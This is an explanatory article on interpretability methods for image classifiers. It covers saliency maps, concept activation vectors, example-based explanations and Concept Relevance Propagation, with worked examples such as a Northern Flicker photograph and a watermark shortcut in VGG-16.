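# Combining saliency maps, concept explanations and example-based explanations for vision models

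## Three kinds of explanation and what each leaves unanswered

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. In computer vision, it deals largely with image classifiers, which give a photograph a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) sorts explanations by the question each one answers: where in the image the model found its evidence, what features it used, or which known case the image resembles. Most methods answer one of these questions, but a hybrid explainer answers at least two about the same prediction and links the answers.

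An image classifier is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The first layer works on the pixel values, and each later layer works on the previous layer's outputs, called activations. Researchers designed most of the older explanation methods for convolutional networks, in which each layer holds a set of channels. A channel is a small grid of activations that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later layers detect something closer to whole parts of objects. The last layer turns the activations it receives into class scores. The channels have no labels, so if training has produced one that responds to red spots, a person still has to find that out.

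*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, that a classifier identified correctly. A heatmap of the pixels that mattered mainly highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This is useful because the model could have relied on the branch instead, but the map doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both were decisive, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Achtibat and colleagues add that such maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird. Maps this similar explain rather little about why the model identified this one as a flicker.

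### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to the model's output. It is normally a post-hoc explanation, computed for a finished model, rather than a built-in explanation, which is part of how the model makes its prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the simplest method. Near a given image, a weighted sum of the pixel values approximates the network's class score, and the weights show which pixels count. These weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Each pixel has three colour values, so the method takes the largest absolute derivative among them. The bright pixels are therefore those where a small change would move the score most. This measures the score's sensitivity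 to each pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributed to the score.

Pixel-level gradient maps are noisy and, worse, can fail to distinguish one class from another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, refined gradient maps for the two classes looked nearly identical. The Grad-CAM method instead uses the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel by the derivative of the class score, averaged over all positions, then adds the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map separates the cat from the dog but is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells covering the whole photograph for two standard networks of the time. Multiplying it by a fine-grained gradient map gave a more detailed map that picked out the stripes of a "tiger cat". This combines two explanations, but both show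 only where the relevant pixels are, so the viewer still has to recognize them as stripes.

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe a method that passes a model's score backwards from the output to the pixels. Each neuron's relevance, its share of the score, is divided among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions (activation times connection weight). If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, though some pixels may end up with negative relevance because they counted against the class. Many sharing rules can satisfy the constraints that define the method, so conserving the total does not determine how much relevance each pixel receives. Bach and colleagues give an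 example of a rule that conserves the total but credits every input with evidence for whatever the model decided.

All three methods need access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) avoid this in *RISE*. They cover the image with thousands of random masks, record the class score each time, and give each pixel the average score over the masks that left it visible. In one of their examples, a standard network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained too few black sheep. The map supports the conclusion that the black sheep led the network to report a cow, but no heatmap over the photograph can confirm what the training data contained.

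*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that saliency maps in general show which pixels were influential but not what those pixels represent. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, point out that one highlighted region can contain several attributes, and that a highlight does not show whether the presence or the absence of a feature supported the class. Their running example is a bee that an expert identifies partly by the absence of a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs, features that have no obvious region to highlight when they are missing.

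A saliency map can also be ambiguous because nobody stated which question it answers. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. If the map highlights the fur, a user with the wrong question in mind will misinterpret it even though the map is correct.

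### Testing whether a map is faithful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Nobody can judge it by eye, because a saliency map that highlights a bird looks right whether or not the model used the bird. Comparing maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects does not help much either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car partly by the road. A map that highlights the road is then correct, but the comparison would count it as a mistake.

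Their alternative is two tests that involve no human judgement. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map has found what the model relied on, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. In the insertion test, the program starts from an image without detail and adds the pixels back, most important first, so a large area under the curve is good.

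"Removing" a pixel is hard to define because a grey hole is itself a visual feature. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may well classify an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so deletion by blurring barely changes the score. They chose a constant colour for deletion and a blurred starting image for insertion.

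The deletion and insertion tests can also rank methods differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion stays fairly close to the real image, at least at first, while insertion from a black canvas starts far from anything the model normally processes. Sharp maps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add more secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion, and its own method leads on that test, but its argument about distance from the real image doesn't depend on that result. Winning on one test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a comparison ought to report both scores and how the pixels were replaced.

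Both tests follow the score of a single class, so, as Elisha and colleagues object, they do not measure whether a map distinguishes that class from a similar one. They also measure only how well the map ranks regions, so a map could score excellently even if every viewer misidentified what the model had found there.

### Concepts

In this literature, a concept is a visual feature that a person can recognise, such as stripes or a yellow beak, matched to a unit or a direction inside the model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to find a direction. One layer's activations for one image form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. An analyst who wants to test "striped" collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the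 network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side. In some of the paper's experiments, 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, a method the paper describes as more robust to perturbations.

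With the CAV in hand, one can ask what happens to a class score if the layer's activations move a tiny step along it. Write h for the function that turns the layer's activations into the class score, and v for the CAV scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the score for one image is then

S = ∇h · v,

the slope of the score in the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), computes this for every image of a class and reports the share for which S is positive:

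TCAV score = (images of the class with S > 0) / (all images of the class).

If the "flicker" output rises along the "red" direction for 80 out of 100 flicker photographs, the score is 0.8. The score ignores how steeply the output rises, so a concept that raises it very slightly in every image scores 1, while one that raises it sharply in half of them may score 0.5.

Any set of images yields a CAV, even a random set, so the method needs a way to reject meaningless ones. Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and, more uncomfortably, "female" for aprons. The test rejected the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer.

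A TCAV score is one number for a whole class, so it doesn't show where a concept appears in an image. A user who learns that red matters to flickers does not learn whether the red in a particular photograph was on the bird's head, in its tail or in berries behind it. Somebody also has to think of the concept beforehand. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, warn that several concepts can each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that drives it is missing from the list. They propose a completeness score, which is roughly the accuracy one can recover from the concept scores alone divided by the model's own accuracy, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. In their extreme example, a model's output depends on whether an odd number of its features is present. An analyst who has found all but one of the features can still do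 no better than guess, so completeness is zero.

The name of a concept can also mislead, because the vector represents whatever the example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues built a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

### The cab-caption experiment

The same 2017 paper contains an early and often repeated test of whether people can read saliency maps. Kim and colleagues made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one version the caption was always right ("cab" under a cab), and in others random words replaced it at a set rate. They trained four networks on four versions, then tested each network on pictures without captions to see what it relied on. If its accuracy stayed high, it had used the object. For cabs, all four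 had relied more on the object than on the caption. TCAV scores for "object" and "caption" closely matched this approximate ground truth.

Then they recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them saliency maps from two of the networks, made with two then-current methods (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). Each person did six tasks. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption had been to the model. Participants correctly identified which of the two had mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps led participants to the right answer, the other method's maps did not.

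Yeh and colleagues describe this result differently, writing that 52% of users identified the source correctly from saliency maps and that users were almost always right when they had TCAV scores instead. In the original experiment, participants saw only saliency maps, and Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV scores against the ground truth themselves. The 52% is how often participants got the right answer from the maps, not a share of participants. Been Kim is an author of both papers, so the later statement may rest on data left out of the first, but the published experiment doesn't show how well people read concept scores.

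The study still raises doubts about saliency maps. The caption sat at the bottom of the picture, apart from the object, so participants faced a question about location, which is the one kind of question a map should answer. But the study covered two networks and two methods from 2017, and it matters more as history than as current evidence.

### Examples

Explaining a prediction by showing comparable images can address at least three different questions: which images resemble this one, which images typify the class, and which training images shaped the model's behaviour. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), distinguishes between them.

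To find examples by resemblance, a program searches the training set for the nearest neighbours of the new photograph. Which images it finds depends on what it compares. Distance between raw pixels reveals something about the data but hardly anything about the model. Many methods therefore measure distance between activations, for example in the last hidden layer, so that two images count as similar if the network has processed them into similar numbers. Another option is to compute a saliency map for every image and search among the maps. Poché and colleagues do not find that any of these choices has prevailed. They also note that the model may give the nearest neighbour a different label from the new photograph, which makes it a confusing example to offer as support.

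Typical images, or prototypes, describe a class as a whole. One can pick them by clustering the dataset and taking an actual image from the centre of each cluster, and some methods add "criticisms", images that the prototypes represent badly. Many such procedures don't use the model, so a typical flicker shows what flickers in the dataset look like but leaves open how the classifier treats them. Clustering the model's activations instead makes the choice of prototypes depend on the model.

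A training image has a causal influence on a model if the model would have behaved differently without it. The direct test is to remove the image, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is impractical for a large network and a million images. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They take the gradients of the loss (the error that training minimises) on the training image and on the new image, and combine them using the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which reflects how quickly the loss on the other training images would rise as the model's weights changed. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks do not meet that assumption, and Poché and colleagues cite work that found the estimates fragile for this reason. They also cite work arguing that the estimates approximate something other than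 the effect of retraining and are still useful for explanation. Other methods avoid the assumption by using checkpoints from the training run, but these must have been saved at the time.

The training images most similar to a photograph are not always the ones that most influenced the model's prediction. Influence functions give more weight to training images with a high loss, the ones the model fits badly. A training image nearly identical to the flicker photograph may have had little effect on the prediction if the model fit it well throughout training, while an odd or mislabelled woodpecker may have had considerable effect. Claiming that the model predicted "flicker" because of a particular training image therefore requires evidence of influence, which a nearest-neighbour search does not provide.

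Even a well-chosen similar example doesn't show which shared feature the model used. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person who sees them together may conclude that the colour mattered when the model used the shape. The flicker's saliency map also left the viewer to guess the feature, but it showed the location, which a pair of similar photographs does not.

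Example images also often illustrate concepts. A reference image is a real image that shows what an internal unit or direction responds to. It need not resemble the photograph being explained or have influenced the model. For example, a channel for black eyes may come with pictures of cats.

### Three degrees of combination

According to Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, saliency maps lack the "what" and concept scores lack the "where". Combining them seems an obvious step, but people mean different things by it. Nguyen and colleagues class TCAV itself as a hybrid because it joins gradients with concepts, which is a classification based on how the method works. A stricter test is whether a method answers two questions about the same prediction. By that test TCAV is a concept method, because it gives only a class-wide number, with no map or example for an individual prediction.

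The loosest form of combination shows several explanations side by side. Mirhaji and colleagues' system, FLUENT, starts with rules written by experts and picks the one that best fits the predicted label and the predicted concepts. Under one such rule, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT highlights a patch of the photograph for each concept that should be present, and shows a reference image of another insect for each concept that should be absent but that the other insect has. All three kinds of explanation appear on one screen under shared names. However, the highlights come from separately trained concept predictors. FLUENT marks the patch that most lowers the concept predictor's score when covered, and the classifier may have used something else. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the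 rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process.

A closer combination uses one explanation to check another. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model with an internal unit that is supposed to represent "bird beak". If running Grad-CAM on that unit, instead of on a class score, produces a heatmap on the beak, we can be more confident that the unit has learned the intended concept. They count this mutual verification among the main advantages of hybrids. It works best for catching failures, such as a heatmap on the bird's feet, because a unit that responds to yellow or to pointed things could also produce a heatmap on the beak.

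The most closely combined explanations derive all their parts from one computation. Concept Relevance Propagation (Achtibat and colleagues) uses a single relevance calculation to score a channel, draw its heatmap and select its reference images. ConEx multiplies a map of where a concept occurs by the relevance that flowed to the class, so a region is highlighted only where both are present. Other researchers build the parts into the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) collects designs that integrate several explanation modules in one network. The best-known components are concept bottleneck models, which predict through a layer of named concepts, and ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a new image with stored ones. In all of these, the heatmap and the concept at least refer to the same event inside the model, which a side-by-side display cannot guarantee.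 A person may still give that event the wrong name, because the channel has no label and somebody has to look at a dozen cropped photographs and decide that they show "red spot".

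## Following one internal concept back to pixels and example images

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues applied to the flicker, splits a saliency map into one map for each channel of a chosen layer. It works on a model that is already trained and doesn't need a list of concepts beforehand. Most of the method comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), developed by Bach and colleagues.

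### How relevance moves back one layer

The sharing rule of LRP is easy to write as a formula. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ (activation times weight) to neuron j in the layer above, where the contributions from all inputs add up to zⱼ. Of j's relevance Rⱼ, neuron i receives

R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Neuron i usually feeds many neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives back from them, Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i ← j). For each j, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (the conservation property). After summing its inputs, each neuron normally applies a simple function to the result, such as setting negative values to zero. Relevance passes back through this function unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

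Implementations conserve relevance only approximately. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, to zⱼ, and this bias absorbs part of the relevance. The formula also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero and the fractions become very large. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use three versions of the rule in the same network. In the final layers, they add a small constant to the denominator. In most of the convolutional layers, they count only positive contributions. In the first layer, they divide relevance equally among the connected inputs, which smooths the map. These choices produce cleaner heatmaps, but they also affect the channel scores.

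### Letting a single channel through

To explain "flicker", LRP starts from the flicker score and sets the scores of all other classes to zero. Otherwise, evidence about every species would end up in the same map. CRP repeats this trick inside the network. When the backward pass reaches the chosen layer, the program keeps the relevance of one channel, c, and sets that of every other channel to zero:

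R(i ← j | c) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ,

where mⱼ is 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 if it does not. The mask keeps the channel's neurons at every position in the image. Below the chosen layer, the pass continues as usual. The relevance that arrives at the pixels forms the concept heatmap, and its sum is the channel's contribution to the class score.

Suppose the flicker score is 10 and the layer has only three channels, which respond to red spots, black eyes and dots. Ordinary LRP gives them relevances of 4, 3 and 3. To draw the heatmap for red spots, the program keeps the 4, sets the other two relevances to 0 and continues back to the pixels. If the pixels of the head contributed 0.6 to the channel's activation and those of the tail 0.2, the head receives 4 × 0.6/0.8 = 3 and the tail receives 1. The table shows the results for all three channels, for this photograph and a second one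 that also scored 10.

| Photograph | Channel | Head | Torso | Tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red spots | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| First | Black eyes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First | Dots | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First | Ordinary map | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | Red spots | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Black eyes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | Dots | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | Ordinary map | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

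For each photograph, the three concept heatmaps necessarily add up to the ordinary map, because the ordinary map is a sum over all the neurons j and each concept heatmap is one channel's part of that sum. The mask doesn't change the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ, which come from the forward pass.

The two photographs have identical ordinary maps, so the maps cannot reveal that red spots contributed 40% of the score in one and 10% in the other. PCX, a later method, compares an image's pattern of contributions with the patterns typical of a class.

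Contributions can also be negative. Achtibat and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female. In one photograph that it correctly classified as female, a channel for shirt collars had negative relevance, meaning the collar counted against that answer. "Share" is therefore a slightly loose word, since two channels could contribute 12 and −2 to a score of 10.

The split also corrects a misleading impression given by ordinary heatmaps. In one example, a dog's fur contributed more to the score than its eye did, but the ordinary heatmap was brightest at the eye because the eye's relevance, though smaller in total, was concentrated in far fewer pixels.

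### Masks in several layers

An analyst can apply masks in more than one layer during the same pass. Selecting two channels in one layer keeps the relevance that passed through either of them, while selecting one channel in each of two layers keeps only the relevance that passed through both. Achtibat and colleagues use this to break a complicated concept into simpler ones. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a kind of bird, they traced a channel they had named "animal on branch" back to channels in lower layers for horizontal wood, brown knobbly texture and colourful feathers.

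The same relevance passes through one layer after another, so adding the scores of "animal on branch" and "colourful feathers", which come from different layers, would count some of it twice. Residual networks (ResNets) also have shortcut connections that carry activations around some layers. Relevance flows back along the same shortcuts, so the concept heatmaps of a bypassed layer add up only to the relevance that went through it. In a 34-layer ResNet, one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average and another received 0.6%. Switching off every channel in the second layer left the network with more than 80% of its original confidence on average, so an analyst who chose that layer would explain very little of the prediction.

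Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, argue that existing procedures for scoring internal neurons do not guarantee comparable results across layers. Their alternative begins with complete paths through the network, each consisting of one neuron per layer. Every path has a relevance, and the relevances of all paths add up to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is then the sum over the paths that pass through it, and one can define conditional relevance in the same way as conditional probability:

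R(A | B) = R(A, B) / R(B).

In the first flicker photograph, red spots have a relevance of 0.4, and the paths from the head through that channel have a relevance of 0.3. The conditional relevance of the head, given red spots, is therefore 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. This is calculated like a conditional probability, but 0.75 is not a probability, because relevance values can be negative. Xiong and colleagues tested the framework on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and found interacting channels that an analysis of one layer at a time can miss.

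### What CRP adds to the flicker

Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a prediction for an image of a Northern Flicker, made by a ResNet trained to distinguish 200 kinds of bird. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the bird's head. They then displayed five channels, naming two of them "dots" and the others "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes". The heatmaps for the red spot and the eyes fell on the head, those for the dots on the torso, and the one for the stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed the most to the prediction, which would have been hard to tell from the ordinary heatmap.

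They also drew a map they call a concept atlas. A program divides the photograph into small regions of similar pixels, adds up each channel's relevance within each region, and colours the region by the channel with the highest total. A second colour marks the channel with the next highest. In the flicker's tail, "red spot" came second, and a closer look shows a strip of red in the tail feathers.

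The example images for the "red spot" channel were all red, which is some evidence that the colour of the red stripe mattered. They are less useful for judging its shape, because they don't show what would happen if the stripe had another outline. To find out, somebody would have to change the outline and run the network again.

Five channels are also only a small part of the explanation. Achtibat and colleagues measured how relevance was distributed over the 512 channels of a late VGG-16 layer, averaging over 250 photographs. It took 58 channels to account for 85% of the positive relevance and 100 to account for 95%. Roughly 300 channels played no part in a typical prediction.

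They then switched channels off by setting their activations to zero, starting with the most relevant. Switching off 14 channels reduced the output for the class by 85%. When they started with the least relevant, the output didn't fall that far until they had switched off about 508 of the 512. This is fairly strong evidence that the ranking reflects what the network used, at least for confident predictions, which were the only ones they tested. The exact percentages are harder to interpret, because a network with hundreds of its channels switched off is processing activations unlike any that occurred in training.

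### Choosing the example images

The usual way to find reference images for a channel is activation maximisation. A program runs the network on every image x in a dataset, adds up the channel's activations over all positions i, and keeps the images with the highest totals:

activation score = Σᵢ zᵢ(x).

Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which keeps the images in which the channel contributed most to a prediction:

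relevance score = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ).

θ stands for the conditions of the backward pass, including the class whose score the pass explains. Both methods have a variant that uses the channel's highest value instead of the sum.

A channel can be very active without contributing anything, because later layers combine it with other channels. Imagine that two channels with activations x₁ and x₂ feed a neuron whose output is

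y = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

In one image x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 10, so y = 0. In another, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, so y = 4. Activation maximisation for the first channel selects the first image, even though the channel has no influence through the neuron there because the neuron's output is zero. Relevance maximisation selects the second image, where the first channel receives 5/4 of the neuron's relevance and the second receives −1/4, which sum to 1.

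In real networks too, the images that activate a channel most can differ from those in which it is most relevant. A channel in the first layer of the bird network responded most strongly to green, so activation maximisation produced green images, but the images with the highest relevance showed that the network used it for yellow. Its weights show that it responds to both colours, but more strongly to pure green. In VGG-16, another channel was most active for brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. For the ambulance image that activated it most, this channel ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the total absolute relevance. For the top alligator image, it ranked second, with 5.1%. The network apparently used this detector of coarse patterns mainly for reptile skin, although the artichoke matched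 the pattern even better.

Relevance maximisation also depends less than activation-based selection on the choice between sum and maximum. For one VGG-16 channel, both variants of relevance maximisation and the activation sum produced underwater and seaside scenes. The activation maximum produced long-haired dogs' legs, and someone who had seen only those images would have named the channel quite differently.

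Choosing examples by relevance favours photographs that the network classifies confidently, because relevance scales with the class score. It may also hide unusual inputs that could activate the channel in future. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the most relevant and the most strongly activating examples. An analyst can also request separate examples for each class. For one channel, the leading classes were strawberries, ambulances and hens, which have little in common except something red.

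The common feature is often hard to spot in whole photographs because they contain too much else. The procedure therefore crops each one to the region that can affect the chosen neuron, draws the channel's heatmap, and blacks out everything where the heatmap falls below a threshold, such as 40% of its maximum. In one set of examples, the channel was responding to stripes on a bird's breast, but a bright red dot on its head drew the eye and, according to a footnote, distracted the researchers too.

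The dataset that supplies the examples matters too. When it contained only birds, the examples often showed whole birds of one species, which shared several features. Adding photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images of many kinds of object, made "red spot" and "dots" easier to recognise. The bird network gives low scores to photographs of other things, so the new photographs would rarely have reached the top of the list. The researchers therefore divided each channel's relevance by the total absolute relevance in its layer. This correction removes the preference for confident predictions. Removing it is sometimes useful, but sometimes lets in images that the network doesn't handle sensibly.

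### The watermark on the safe

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. Achtibat and colleagues found one in a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a safe, the ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the image had a watermark. To find the channels responsible, they ranked channels by their total relevance inside this band.

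Activation maximisation suggested that the leading channels encoded white strokes. The examples for channel 361 (filter 361 in the paper) included spider webs and whiskers, and the examples for the top six channels gave no sign of watermarks. Relevance maximisation mostly returned images containing written characters. The activation-based description was correct, since letters in a watermark are white strokes, but it didn't show what the network mostly used these channels for.

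They then reversed the search and looked for the classes to which channel 361 contributed most, which included whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets, can openers and safes. Many of the photographs had similar watermarks in thin white lettering that is easy to overlook, and the channel's heatmaps fell on the letters. So the network had learned one shortcut that helped it with several unrelated classes. But channel 361 also contributed to pumas and spider webs, where the heatmaps fell on the whiskers and the webs. Deleting the channel might therefore harm predictions that properly depend on it. The paper suggests correcting the affected classes separately.

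To test how much the network relied on the watermark, the researchers took the 20 channels with the most relevance inside the band and set them to zero one after another. The channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. The paper concludes that the network can identify a safe in other ways and works correctly without the watermark. This seems somewhat too strong for a test on one photograph. Switching off a channel removes its response everywhere, including to any white lines on the safe itself, and channels outside the top 20 may still have responded to the letters. Painting over the watermarks in a few hundred photographs would be a more direct test.

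The same procedure produced a different result for a photograph of a man standing in water, which the network classified as "swimming trunks". The most relevant channels responded to skin, hair and water, and none of the top five responded to the trunks. When the researchers switched off the channels for bare skin, the network's confidence fell quickly. The heatmaps alone could not have shown how this case differed from the safe, because in both cases they highlighted something other than the object.

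A more thorough test in the same paper used a network that classifies skin lesions. Many photographs in its training data contain colourful sticking plasters, and CRP identified a channel that responded to them. The researchers copied the activations of a plaster into 160 random images without one. On average, the score for ordinary moles, a benign class, rose more than any other. When they replaced the plaster's activations with those of bare skin in 25 images that did contain a plaster, the score for moles fell. Changing activations inside the network is not quite the same as putting a plaster on somebody's skin. But this test is better evidence of a shortcut than the experiment with the safe, because it changed one specific feature in both directions and over many images.

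### When a channel is not one concept

The masks in CRP act on whole channels, and for simplicity Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept. They acknowledge that networks often spread a concept over several channels. However, channels that look redundant from their activations may be what the network uses to tell similar objects apart. In VGG-16, for example, four channels all responded to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, their activation maps were partly alike, but the channels for round buttons supported "remote control", while the one for keyboard keys counted against it. On a photograph of a laptop, these roles were almost exactly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance in either case but mattered for typewriters.

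The opposite problem is a polysemantic channel, which responds to several unrelated features. Its heatmap still correctly shows where its relevance went, but the reference images may illustrate another feature. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found a neuron that responded to both lipstick and boars, and another to both hairy dogs and mazes. With the first neuron, a user could see a heatmap on a boar beside reference images of lipstick and not understand how they relate.

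PURE separates such features by looking at what feeds the neuron. It assumes that each feature reaches the neuron through its own set of channels in the layer below. For each of the 100 images that excite the neuron most, a program estimates the contribution of every lower-layer channel i to the neuron's activation A:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂A/∂Aᵢ.

Each image then has a list of contributions, and a clustering algorithm sorts the lists into groups, usually two. The method treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron and assigns a new image to the group whose average list is closest to that image's list.

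To check the result, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the images to the relevant parts and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. Groups based on contributions from lower layers were more distinct than groups based on activations in the neuron's own layer, probably because activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but clustering by activations could separate two such images because one also contained an aeroplane or a boat.

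The method requires the analyst to choose the number of groups, and if that number is two, the clustering algorithm will return two groups even when the neuron has only one feature. The method also starts from the images that excite the neuron most, so it may miss features that the network uses but that excite the neuron only weakly. A high CLIP score doesn't guarantee that people would find the groups easier to understand, and the paper leaves testing this for later work.

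Even when a channel has only one feature, somebody has to name it. Achtibat and colleagues say that "red spot" and "black eyes" are their own subjective readings of the examples, and that a network need not use the same concepts as people. For a user study, they used a program called MILAN to describe the reference images, then edited the descriptions where necessary. This makes naming less dependent on one observer, but the program uses the same selected images and can make the same mistakes. A wrong name doesn't change the heatmap or the contribution, so neither can be used to detect it.

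### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

The CRP experiments used convolutional networks, but many newer vision models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information between patches. It computes a weight for each pair of patches, then replaces each patch's list with a weighted sum of lists derived from all the patches.

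This complicates LRP because its basic rule divides relevance among inputs that a layer multiplies by fixed weights, while attention weights depend on the image. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two solutions. One treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the lists being mixed and none goes to the computation that produced the weights. The other also assigns relevance to the attention weights and traces it further back. These two versions of LRP can credit different inputs for the same prediction. LRP scores in transformers can also disagree with leave-one-out tests, which remove one piece of the input at a time and measure what changes.

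Researchers disagree about the rules in other ways too. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations used LRP only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP must also assign relevance to positional information, which earlier versions for transformers had neglected. Anyone who reports a concept's contribution in a transformer should therefore state the exact rules used to calculate it.

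Transformers also lack the tidy grids of channels that CRP masks. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in reconstructing the original activations and for using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one recognisable thing, which would reduce the problem of polysemantic channels. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on the activations of randomly chosen image patches.

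Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the patches where such a feature is most active, which people commonly use to interpret it, can be misleading. They trained an autoencoder for each layer of a CLIP vision transformer on 500 million patches from ImageNet, then used a version of LRP to trace individual features back to the input. A feature they named "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. LRP traced it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature appeared only when there was also a frowning face. Attention had carried the information from there to the floor patch.

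To estimate how common this is, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in every layer by hand. Mismatches between the most active patches and the relevant ones were rare in early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. They then ran insertion tests that tracked the feature's activation instead of a class score. The activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by relevance than by activation. Ranking by relevance had a modest advantage even for features whose activity was in the expected place. They concede that judging mismatches by eye is subjective, but the insertion tests do not depend on that judgement. The tests show what causes the feature to activate, but not whether the feature then affected any prediction.

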